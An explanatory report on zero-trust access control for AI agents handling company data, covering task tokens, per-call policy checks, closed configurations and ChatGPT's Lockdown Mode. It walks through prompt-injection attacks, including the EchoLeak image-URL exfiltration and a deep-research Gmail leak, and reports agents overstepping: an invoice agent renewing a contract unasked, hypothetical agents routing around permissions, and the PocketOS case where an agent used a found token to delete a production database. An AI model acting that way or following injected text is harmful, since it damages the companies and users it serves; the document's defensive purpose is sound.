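# Zero-trust policies for AI agents that handle sensitive company data: what a closed configuration blocks and what it costs

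## AI agents in core business systems and the idea of zero trust

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools and choosing its own steps. Companies use agents to process invoices, answer customers, update personnel files and repair production software. To do this work, an agent needs access to core business systems, the software that holds a company's essential records, such as accounts, payroll, customer data and production databases. Zero trust is a computer security principle that predates AI agents. An organisation that follows it trusts no user, device or program by default and checks each request for access. The principle does not specify how strict those checks should be, and the strictest setting refuses nearly every request.

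The word "agent" has no settled technical meaning. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, noted this in a filing to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and described what agents have in common: they decide what actions to take and then take them, using outside tools and services on a user's behalf. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent's work as a cycle. The system receives instructions, uses them to fetch further information, processes that information, may act, and returns a response. It may repeat the cycle several times before it finishes. The paper excludes chatbots that answer only from their training data.

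### Tool calls and connections

A language model on its own produces only text. A layer of ordinary software, called the harness, connects it to its instructions, its tools and a place to run. To get a customer's record, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives the details. The harness passes the request to the relevant program and returns the result to the model as text. Sending an email or making a payment also takes a tool call. A company can control what the model does at this point, because it can inspect each tool call before the program acts on it, whatever happened inside the model beforehand.

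An agent usually connects to a service, such as a mailbox or a ticketing system, through a connector. Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic developed and later donated to the Linux Foundation. MCP lets a model discover which tools a service offers and call them. It handles permissions through an older standard, OAuth, under which a service issues an access token that a program presents with its requests. A token can grant narrow or very broad access. A single connector to a ticketing system may let an agent search tickets, change them and administer the whole service, all of which carry quite different risks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, therefore distinguishes connecting a tool from granting permission to use everything behind it.

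An agent also needs an identity to act under, and people are often careless about which one they give it. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, people commonly give an agent their own work passwords. The company's logs then record the agent's actions under the employee's name, so nobody can tell afterwards which of the two did what. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's account creates the same problem, and it can reach everything the employee can. Developers in a hurry tend to use a long-lived API key instead, a fixed string of characters that gives access to a service. Such a key doesn't verify who is using it and usually gives access to far more than the task requires.

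The alternative is to give each agent its own account, tied to the person or system it works for, with credentials that expire quickly. In an overview of filings to NIST, Technology Policy Institute (2026) found a large group of companies asking for roughly this, including Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare. The telecoms company Ericsson called agents "new insiders", which is apt because an agent with its own account resembles a new employee more than an outside attacker.

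### From the trusted network to the checked request

For decades, companies protected their computers much as they protected their buildings, by guarding the entrance. Firewalls kept strangers out, and anyone who had logged in to the internal network could reach a wide range of systems. But an intruder who got in had the same access and could move from one system to the next. Then staff began working from home and on their own devices, and companies moved their data to cloud services, which made it hard to say where the internal network ended.

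The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security specialists, publicised the case against relying on a network boundary in 2004. In 2010 John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the broader idea "zero trust". Google rebuilt its internal access along these lines after an intrusion in 2009. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published as NIST Special Publication 800-207, sets out the principle for US federal agencies and is the standard reference.

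They define zero trust as a collection of ideas for reducing uncertainty in "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation regards as already compromised. "Least privilege" means that a user or program gets only the rights its task needs, such as reading but not writing or deleting, and only for as long as it needs them. "Per-request" means that passing one check doesn't count toward the next, so permission to open the customer database doesn't include permission to open payroll. Because the organisation assumes that an attacker is already inside the network, it checks a request from headquarters as strictly as one from a café.

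The publication is looser about how often to check requesters than its definition of zero trust is. Under one of its seven basic tenets, access is granted per session, and it is enough to have evaluated the requester "sometime recently". This hardly matters for an employee who opens a few records in an afternoon, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and a check at the start reveals little about the last of them.

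In a zero-trust system, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, based on the requester's identity, the state of the device, the sensitivity of the resource and circumstances such as the time of day or earlier behaviour. A policy enforcement point carries out the decision by opening, monitoring and closing the connection. Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain where these components belong. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, and everybody in the boarding area is then trusted, whichever gate they walk to. They call the boarding area an implicit trust zone. Zero trust shrinks this zone by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to the resource it protects. For an agent, that would mean a check in front of the payment function itself, in addition to any check at login.

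### Why agents strain the model

Access control developed for two kinds of requester, employees and conventional programs. Employees have broad rights, but they also have judgment and ask when something looks odd. Conventional programs have no judgment, but they follow steps a developer defined and stop when the input does not fit. OpenAI's guide compares an agent with both on the task of processing invoices. Suppose the agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It needs the service to finish the invoices, so it tries to renew. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit. An employee would see that this is a new contract and pass it to someone with authority to sign. A conventional program would have no rule for it and would halt. The agent may well pay, and every technical check would pass, although nobody had asked it to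 enter into a contract.

Rose and colleagues described a human version of this problem. An attacker who takes over a human resources employee's account and computer may still be able to read the employee database, because the account is authorized to read it. Zero trust keeps the attacker from moving to other systems, and software that looks for unusual access patterns may catch the misuse. Rose and colleagues also warned that someone might trick a software agent into doing a task that the person was not authorized to do. In 2020 the warning concerned only programs that help administer network security, but it now applies to any agent that reads incoming mail.

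The usual attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. This works because a language model receives both instructions and data as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In indirect prompt injection, the kind that matters most for agents, the instructions are in a web page, a document or the output of a tool. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a line, invisible to a human reader, telling the agent to send the payment to a different bank account. Anthropic points out that each additional tool gives an attacker another way in, and that a task with many steps gives an attacker many opportunities.

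Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call the result a "hijacked authorized agent". Such an agent does not need to steal a password or raise its privileges, because it already has a valid login and the right permissions. It can smuggle data out in its ordinary encrypted traffic with the company that hosts its model. Li and colleagues doubt that pattern-spotting software will help much, because the agent's behaviour stays broadly consistent with its role. They write about scientific supercomputers, where an agent typically inherits access to all of a user's files across several projects. A company that issues narrower accounts exposes less, but their core argument still applies, because verifying who is making a request does not establish that the request is part of the task.

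Developers train models to refuse hidden instructions, but few security specialists would rely on that training to protect a company's accounts. The Technology Policy Institute reports that filings cited attacks that were adapted to the defence they faced and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Several respondents, including the security firm CrowdStrike and the AI company Perplexity, asked for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model.

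An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic gives three hypothetical examples. A user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only the messages that fit both descriptions, and the agent deletes everything that fits either. An agent without access to email finds that it can pass a message along by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A third agent, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information, all of which it was allowed to read. Anthropic sells agents, so acknowledging these risks is hardly in its commercial interest. In each example, the agent stays within its permissions and pursues the goal it was given. The harm comes from its ability to find a route that the user did not spell out, which is also the reason for using an agent.

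This makes least privilege hard to apply. An administrator can list the permissions a payroll program needs because the program does the same thing every month, but an agent's needs depend on what it finds as it works. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST still intends to apply the 2020 publication to agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's broader enquiry that the fundamental principles of security remain relevant and need adapting. OpenAI's guide recommends one such adaptation, which is to grant permissions for the current task and let them expire when it ends, instead of granting them to the agent permanently.

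### Two meanings of "zero trust"

People use "zero trust" in two senses. In the NIST publication, it means checking every request, and in a well-run company most requests will pass. More loosely, it means refusing nearly every request because an untrusted agent should not be allowed to do much. People confuse the two partly because of the name and partly because both senses require a justification for access.

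Rose and colleagues themselves reject the second reading. They consider the extreme case of cutting a resource off from the network and letting people reach it only from a terminal connected directly to it. They call this "disproportionately restrictive in the majority of cases" and add that it could prevent work from getting done. Elsewhere they ask for a balance between security, availability, usability and cost. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) summarizes the principle as trusting nothing, verifying everything and assuming that a breach has already occurred, and presents it as a way to deploy autonomous agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) goes further. It describes four grades through which agents can rise, from an "intern" that may only read and report to a "principal" that acts alone within its domain, and presents all four as zero trust.

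Official guidance also urges caution with agents without calling for them to be blocked entirely. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed, the guidance warns organisations against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data and critical systems, and advises them to start with low-risk tasks and extend autonomy later.

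This report calls the second meaning a "closed configuration". In a closed configuration, the system refuses whatever the company has not granted for the present task, and nobody can approve an exception on the spot. A zero-trust system can enforce this policy or a far more permissive one with the same decision and enforcement points. If the invoice agent tried to renew a subscription, a closed configuration would refuse the request. Under OpenAI's guide, the agent would pause and ask for a decision, which is still zero trust but no longer closed.

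A closed configuration is one of four settings that companies can choose between, or combine for different kinds of action:

- In a closed configuration, the agent can do only what the company has granted for the present task, with no appeal during the work.
- With an allowlist, also called a whitelist, the company names the tools, commands or destinations that the agent may use without asking, and a separate rule governs everything else.
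- Under human confirmation, the agent pauses until a person approves or rejects the action.
- Under automated review, a separate model, rather than a person, judges each action before it runs.

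## How a zero-trust policy decides on a single action

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to pay the week's approved invoices. Most of the agent's tool calls will be routine payments, but one will try to renew the document-signing subscription from OpenAI's example. Zero trust treats each call as a separate request. Each call passes through a series of components between the model's proposal and the entry in the company's log, and almost any of them can stop it.

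### From identity to a short-lived credential

The sequence begins before the first payment, when the agent's runtime (the program and machine it runs on) proves what it is and receives an identity that other systems can verify. A name isn't enough, because anyone can copy one. OpenAI builds this identity from several facts, including an inventory of the agent's software, the running program, the task and often the session. According to *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by Pomerium, which sells access controls, Anthropic expects even small deployments to base agent identities on cryptographic keys. If the proof fails, the system issues no credentials and the task doesn't start.

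The system also has to identify the person the agent is acting for. It uses the clerk's verified login and the requested task to check whether the clerk may delegate this kind of work, and rejects the request if not. The agent's rights cannot exceed the clerk's and should usually be far narrower. *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a FedScoop opinion piece by the head of a security vendor, gives the example of a purchasing specialist who has access to several document stores, but whose agent may need only to read documents in one of them.

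The system uses these two identities to create a task token, a signed digital record that is tied to the agent's runtime and to the clerk and sets out the purpose and limits of the work. The token doesn't give access to anything by itself. For the agent to make a payment, the harness must present the token to a credential service, which issues a short-lived credential for one system and one kind of action. If the request falls outside the token's limits, the service refuses the exchange and the agent never reaches the payment system. OpenAI also advises companies to keep credentials out of the context window, the text that the model works from, so that the model can't leak them.

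Credentials should expire quickly because many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. In its August 2026 post, NIST warned that people often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. It pointed to Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which also requires the requester to prove that it holds a secret key tied to the token. NIST also named two other specifications that suit agents. Rich Authorization Requests can describe one permitted payment, whereas an older token might cover payments in general. Transaction Tokens carry the terms of a task along a chain of agents, so an agent that passes work to another can also pass on narrower rights.

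Every later check relies on the signature on these tokens. NIST (2026) completed its guidance on protecting tokens in September. The guidance cites an attack in which foreign hackers forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency (Help Net Security, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, 2026). Anyone who stole the key for task tokens could write their own permissions. The guidance covers how organisations can protect keys, verify tokens, limit their lifetimes and revoke them. It applies to agents, though NIST acknowledges that agents raise wider identity and access problems that the guidance doesn't address.

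### Six conditions

At the payment system, a policy enforcement point holds the call and sends its details to the policy decision point. The decision is a conjunction, which means that every condition must be true:

run = identity ∧ delegation ∧ task scope ∧ data class ∧ arguments ∧ destination

The symbol ∧ means "and". Each condition answers a question about the call:

- Identity: is this the expected agent, running the expected software?
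- Delegation: did someone with the necessary authority start this task, and is the token still valid?
- Task scope: does the action belong to the task?
- Data class: may this task use data this sensitive?
- Arguments: are the details of the call, such as the vendor and the amount, within the limits?
- Destination: may the money or data go to this account or address?

When a call must pass every check, a single failure blocks it, whereas a system that adds up scores can let strong results on other checks make up for the failure. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that combines both methods. Separate language models assess identity, certificates and threats, and a refusal by any one of them blocks the request. The models that assess data policy, compliance and logs only contribute to a weighted trust score, so a request for data that the policy forbids could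 pass if everything else about it looked good enough.

Sometimes the decision point can't determine whether a condition holds. A file may have no sensitivity label, or the list of approved vendors may be offline. If the system allowed such calls, an attacker could gain access by suppressing information, and an ordinary outage would remove the protection for everyone. The system therefore has to withhold permission when it can't verify a condition.

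Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, built this principle into a layer of software between agents and their tools. Their system compares a proposed action with the company's rules and reaches one of three results:

- It denies the action if any matching rule forbids it.
- Otherwise, it sends the action to a person for review if a matching rule calls for review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches at all.
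- It allows the action in all remaining cases.

A single prohibition blocks an action, no matter how many other rules would permit it or what order the rules are in. Evidence must also be of the type a rule requires. If a rule requires an approved change record, ten weaker documents can't replace it. An agent therefore can't turn a refusal into a permission by leaving out required evidence.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues prove this guarantee only for actions that match no prohibition. If an agent doesn't report that a file is secret, a rule against sending secret files might not stop the agent from sending it. The sensitivity label therefore has to be compulsory, and the decision point should get it from the system that stores the file rather than from the agent.

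Mohsenzadegan and colleagues send unknown actions to a person so that their system doesn't permanently block every new action. A closed configuration has no such review during the task, so it denies actions that would otherwise go to a person. It can therefore only allow or deny an action.

### The subscription renewal

The routine invoice payments meet all six conditions. The renewal fails only the task scope condition, because it is a new contract. It meets the other five because the agent is genuine, the clerk started the task, the payment uses only ordinary billing data, the vendor and the amount are within the limits, and the money would go to the vendor's usual account.

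The decision point can't work this out from the payment alone. If the task token allows any payment to an approved vendor up to a certain amount, the renewal will go through. Someone has to express the scope in terms that software can test, for example by requiring an approved invoice number and a matching purchase order with every payment. The renewal has neither, so the rule on missing information stops it. This wouldn't help if the agent could create purchase orders itself, so the company would have to reserve that right for someone else. Much of the difficulty of zero trust for agents is writing down what a task includes. Some systems deal with this by writing a new policy for each task.

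In a closed configuration, the system refuses the renewal and the agent carries on with the other invoices. The subscription lapses unless somebody notices. If the company wanted to keep it, the refusal was a false denial, meaning that the system blocked a legitimate and needed action. An administrator can widen the grant for a later task. OpenAI wants operators to learn which limit stopped the agent and what evidence would justify an exception. A company with a closed configuration needs that information just as much, because it shows which grants are too narrow.

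### Execution, outbound traffic and revocation

When the decision point allows a call, the agent's software runs it in an isolated environment, such as a container that limits which files, programs and networks the call can reach. OpenAI points out that a harness doesn't provide this isolation by itself. If a command tries to open a file outside the permitted area, the environment should block it, even though the decision point approved the command.

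The service receiving the connection should also check the caller. According to Pomerium's summary of Anthropic's guide, each service accepts connections only from callers listed in its policy. The guide treats barriers within the network as a secondary defence, because an intruder who gets past one can use any service that accepts all callers.

Egress control then limits where data can go by blocking outgoing connections to any address that isn't on the approved list. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a person must approve each reply before the agent sends it, the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. A command line with unrestricted internet access is especially risky, because an agent can use it to get around the limits on its other tools.

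The log should record who started the task, which agent acted, which policy applied, what the agent tried to do and where, any approvals, and the result. It should include refused calls, so that investigators can tell blocked attempts from completed ones. OpenAI advises companies to leave out or redact sensitive content, because a log containing customer data is itself a privacy risk. If the log is unavailable, the strictest policy refuses the call, because nobody could later establish what happened.

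Mohsenzadegan and colleagues make their log tamper-evident by linking the entries. For each record R, their software computes a digital fingerprint h from the record and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ)

SHA256 is a standard function for making these fingerprints, and ‖ means the software joins the two pieces of data. Altering an old record changes its fingerprint and all those that follow. But an intruder with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain, so the company must keep a recent fingerprint somewhere else or sign the entries with a separate key.

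When the task ends, the agent's temporary access expires. If something goes wrong earlier, the security team has to stop the agent and separately cancel its credentials, because another service may already hold them and cancelling them doesn't halt work in progress. The team also has to confirm that downstream services no longer accept the credentials. None of these steps recovers money the agent has already paid out, so OpenAI asks companies to identify the most serious result an agent can complete before a person or another system makes an independent decision.

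### Why the check sits outside the model

A check outside the model doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack or interpreting its task correctly. Telling the model to stay within its task and asking it to confirm each action would be simpler, but a hidden instruction that causes the model to propose a payment may also cause it to approve one. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues describe this arrangement as a circular trust model, since the same component proposes and approves the action.

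In October 2026 NIST took a similar position in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and call for deterministic access decisions, meaning that the same facts always lead to the same decision. NIST adds that "guardrails alone are insufficient". One of its concerns is the "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its own legitimate rights.

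Removing a tool is also more reliable than telling the model not to use it. If the harness offers no payment function, the model can still write a payment request, but no program will carry it out. An instruction such as "do not renew subscriptions" leaves the function in place, and the model has to weigh that instruction against everything else it reads. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a coding agent that reads text telling it to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The repository's rules should block both changes, whatever the agent decides. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT likewise switches off certain tools.

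However, a company has to remove the capability completely. NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain further access, so hiding the payment function does little if a working key remains in a configuration file. Software updates can also restore a capability, for instance by letting a read-only connector change records. OpenAI advises companies to keep such additions switched off until their owner has reviewed them. The invoice agent still needs to make payments, so the company can replace its general payment tool with one that pays only approved invoices.

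A useful test from Anthropic for these choices is whether a control makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. Its guide prefers "a control that removes a capability over a control that throttles it", on the grounds that an attacker using AI has endless patience and almost no costs. Howard (2026), who has written a book on security strategy, partly disagrees in his critique *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, because attackers also have to pay for their AI and have limited budgets. Slowing them down therefore has some value, but that is a weak reason to leave an agent with a payment tool it doesn't need.

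There is also an argument for letting language models make access decisions, since they can interpret unusual requests that rules don't anticipate. In the design by Roy and colleagues, models made the decisions and reached 95.0% accuracy on test scenarios. The researchers used settings meant to make a model answer the same request the same way each time, and they argue that one compromised model could not grant access on its own. But at 95% accuracy, an agent that made 200 tool calls would meet about ten wrong decisions, some of them needless refusals and others improper permissions. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and several models may misjudge the same deceptive request.

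Mohsenzadegan and colleagues found that their fixed rules gave no improper permissions in 60,000 artificial cases. The cases came with predetermined answers, so the result shows that the software applied its policy correctly, but it is little evidence of whether a company's policy is sensible. On a separate set of 150 cases based on European and Austrian regulation, a language model agreed with human judges more closely than the fixed rules did, because the rules were more cautious. Models may therefore be better at judging unclear cases, while fixed rules are better at enforcing a limit. OpenAI likewise says that a reviewing model can flag doubts and recommend human review, but should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

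### How the published guidance compares

OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST all recommend separate identities for agents, narrow access that expires, and controls outside the model. OpenAI advises placing those controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, as do Rose and colleagues.

Anthropic's May 2026 guide sorts its controls into three tiers. The Anthropic blog post announcing the guide calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium and IDSA's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* call them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, as does a sentence Pomerium quotes from the guide. "Advanced" is thus the middle tier in the blog post and the top tier in the guide, so a company that says it meets the "Advanced" tier should say which one it means.

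The guide's Foundation tier already blocks anything an agent's role doesn't permit. The Enterprise tier also bases decisions on circumstances such as the time and the sensitivity of the data, and the Advanced tier checks permission again at every action. Checking each tool call, as in the invoice example, therefore belongs to the Advanced tier, which Anthropic intends for regulated industries and others for whom a breach would be especially serious. OpenAI expects a check during the task for every consequential action, whatever the industry.

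OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST all leave room for a person's decision, and none of them recommends a closed configuration as the general rule. Anthropic's guide calls for human approval of high-risk actions, and NIST's principles call for human involvement as the stakes rise. Under all three, someone at the company could probably approve the subscription renewal while the agent was still working.

Howard criticises Anthropic's paper for naming no authors and citing no sources. It mentions outside standards, including NIST's 2020 publication, but has no reference list. Howard also found that it wrongly traces zero trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis, omitting the Jericho Forum and Kindervag, and reports a nonexistent 2027 deadline for all US federal agencies. Howard argues that without sources, readers can judge the parts they can't check only by the mistakes they can catch. This is a fair warning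 about the paper's claims regarding attackers, but it matters less for the controls, which Howard considers competent. OpenAI, which lists its references, recommends many of the same controls, and Sean Connelly, who co-wrote the NIST publication, recommended Anthropic's paper.

NIST has no product to sell, but its work on agents is unfinished. Biometric Update reports that the agency acknowledges current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten principles. It plans to test them in laboratory demonstrations with commercially available products, then publish a practice guide with example systems.

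## What a fully closed configuration blocks and what still gets through

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in OpenAI's ChatGPT, is the best documented product that switches off whole kinds of action, as a closed configuration does. OpenAI built it mainly to prevent data theft, so its rules are easiest to understand alongside an explanation of how an agent can leak data.

### How an agent leaks data

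An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads hostile content, reads sensitive data, and sends that data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its usual name. The agent can read the hostile content and the sensitive data in either order, because both stay in its context window until the session ends. A company can therefore stop the theft by preventing any one of the three steps.

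Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. In one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision. Meta's example is an email assistant, which could follow the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, working without access to private data, or sending mail only to trusted recipients. These restrictions would respectively prevent it from reading mail from new customers, using earlier correspondence, or replying to strangers.

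A flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, shows the whole sequence in a commercial product. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it in May, and Aim published the details in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which began with an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the employee who received it later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot fetched the email along with internal material and followed the instructions. Its answer included an image's web address with confidential data packed into it. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically, without a click, and that request carried the data to the attacker.

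The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting hidden instructions, its filter for removing outside links from answers, and its list of approved addresses for loading images. The list failed because an approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request, so it passed the data on. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton (2026), calls an egress allowlist the strongest control against prompt injection, arguing that stolen data then has nowhere to go. That is true only if no approved address forwards requests or lets outsiders read what it receives.

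*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on its customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of its kind in a working product, but Willison lists similar demonstrations against commercial products going back to April 2023. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws he lists, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

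A closed configuration goes further than Meta's rule and, without a specific grant, refuses every kind of action in this table:

| Action | Harm that refusal prevents | Ordinary work lost | Part of a data theft that refusal breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web access | Hostile pages reach the agent, or data leaves inside a requested address | Checking current prices or a supplier's website | Reading hostile content, sending data out |
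| Outbound messages | The agent forwards private records to an attacker | Answering customers, chasing late payments | Sending data out |
| Writes and deletions | The agent corrupts or destroys records | Correcting an address, posting an invoice | Sending data out, if outsiders can see the result |
| Code with network access | Code leaks passwords or downloads malware | Installing software packages, testing against a live service | Reading hostile content, sending data out |
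| Unapproved connectors | A compromised tool feeds the agent instructions or collects its data | Trying a new service, linking to a partner's system | Any of the three, depending on the tool |
| New credentials | The agent reaches systems outside its task | Repairing a failed login, setting up a service | Reading sensitive data |
| Calls to other agents | The agent borrows another agent's rights or spreads hostile instructions | Handing over specialist work | Any of the three, depending on the other agent |

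### What Lockdown Mode disables

OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans in February 2026. In June it extended the mode to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends the mode for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations.

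Lockdown Mode targets the last step of a data theft by using fixed limits outside the model to cut connections through which data could leave ChatGPT. Hostile instructions can still get in. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of both the focus on outgoing data and the fixed limits, and argues that cutting these connections reduces an agent's usefulness far less than keeping it away from private data or outside content. Willison also points out that the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT without it isn't robustly protected against a determined attacker.

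OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists the restrictions:

- Live browsing: ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live request to an outside site. Search results may be old or missing.
- Images: ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers and can't fetch them from the web. Users can still upload images and generate new ones.
- Deep research: this feature, which searches many sources and writes a report, is off.
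- Agent mode: ChatGPT can't carry out multi-step tasks on the user's behalf.
- Canvas networking: users can't approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.
- File downloads: ChatGPT can't download files for data analysis, though it can analyse files that the user uploads.

The image rule closes the kind of exit that EchoLeak used. The rule on deep research also guards against a known type of attack. *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that researchers at the security firm Radware had found a flaw in the feature that could expose users' linked Gmail accounts. Hidden instructions in an email could make the feature look for sensitive messages and then visit an attacker's web address with their contents included in it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its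 own computers might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence that anyone fell victim to it. With deep research off, employees have to collect and compare sources by hand.

Letting the agent read stored copies of web pages is a compromise. Blocking web access entirely would also keep out hostile pages, but it would leave the agent with no web information beyond its training data. OpenAI allows the stored copies and accepts that some may contain hidden instructions. A buyer can still use them for background on a supplier, but the prices in them may be out of date.

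The Canvas rule is strictly closed because the user cannot approve an exception. Lockdown Mode as a whole is slightly looser, because the owner of a personal account can switch it off for a single chat from a menu. An employee in a hurry may well do so. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* judged that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful, which gives people a reason to switch it off.

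### What administrators can leave open

Lockdown Mode's treatment of apps, which connect ChatGPT to services such as mailboxes and file stores, depends on the account. On personal and self-managed business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and blocks writes that conflict with its protections. Users lose features including finance and shopping.

In a managed workspace, which administrators run for a whole organisation, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically switch off every app. Some critical work depends on apps, so administrators choose which ones stay on and which actions each allows. Two companies can therefore both use Lockdown Mode while only one lets ChatGPT write to its customer database. To restore a capability that the mode blocks for an employee, a workspace owner has to remove that employee from the Lockdown Mode role.

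OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the result of each action. It recommends against using untrusted apps at all, and against letting ChatGPT write in trusted apps if an outsider might see the result. For example, a comment on a public support ticket can carry customer data out of a company just as an email can. Writes that only trusted colleagues can see are safer. Reads are even safer, but they can still expose sensitive data.

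Clinton suggests that if an agent handles email and also uses web search results, it should only create drafts for a person to review and send. The agent keeps most of its usefulness, since writing a reply takes longer than sending it. A company can do the same in a closed configuration by never granting the agent the right to send. Employees then send the messages from an ordinary mail program, so the agent doesn't need to ask for permission.

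Until recently, administrators could also use connectors that searched a synced copy of a company's files. *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (Help Net Security, June 2026) reported that these carried less risk than live connectors because searching the copy sends no request to an outside service. OpenAI retired the administrator-managed version on October 16, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, and now directs organisations to live apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams. New controls let some administrators restrict the content that ChatGPT can reach in Google Drive, Teams and Outlook. A company that relied on synced copies may now have to choose between a live connection and no connection.

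Unapproved connectors are also dangerous because a compromised tool can both run hostile code and give the agent hostile instructions through its results. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes directories of vetted tools as one response. Companies can test anything outside the directory in an isolated environment before it gets access to real data. Employees have to wait for that test, which may stall a project with an outside partner.

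Lockdown Mode doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own defaults. In OpenAI's cloud, setup scripts run with full internet access, but by default Codex turns it off before the agent starts. On a developer's computer, OpenAI's default isolated environment also keeps the network off.

Developers have good reason to turn on Codex's internet access, since most software depends on packages from public sites. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that this can leak code and passwords or put malware in the finished product. In its example, a bug report contains a command that would send part of a project's history to an outside server. Developers can limit Codex to a list of addresses and to requests that only fetch information, but data can still get out under either limit. OpenAI's ready-made list includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account, and the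 EchoLeak attack sent data out in a request to fetch an image. If a company puts its staff in Lockdown Mode but lets Codex reach the whole web, data can still leave through Codex, which is a larger opening than the one Lockdown Mode closes.

A software flaw can also defeat a restriction that administrators have set correctly. Check Point researchers found one that let conversation data leak with Lockdown Mode on, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. OpenAI fixed it on September 18, 2026, and Check Point retested and confirmed the fix, according to Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations*.

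### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. No attacker was involved. During a routine job, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. To do this, it looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, but the token gave access to everything in the account.

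PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the backups were deleted too. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data, but Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported about 30 hours of chaos at PocketOS. Crane and Railway disagree about how much Railway's design is to blame, but they agree that the agent found the token by itself and that the token's permissions were far too broad.

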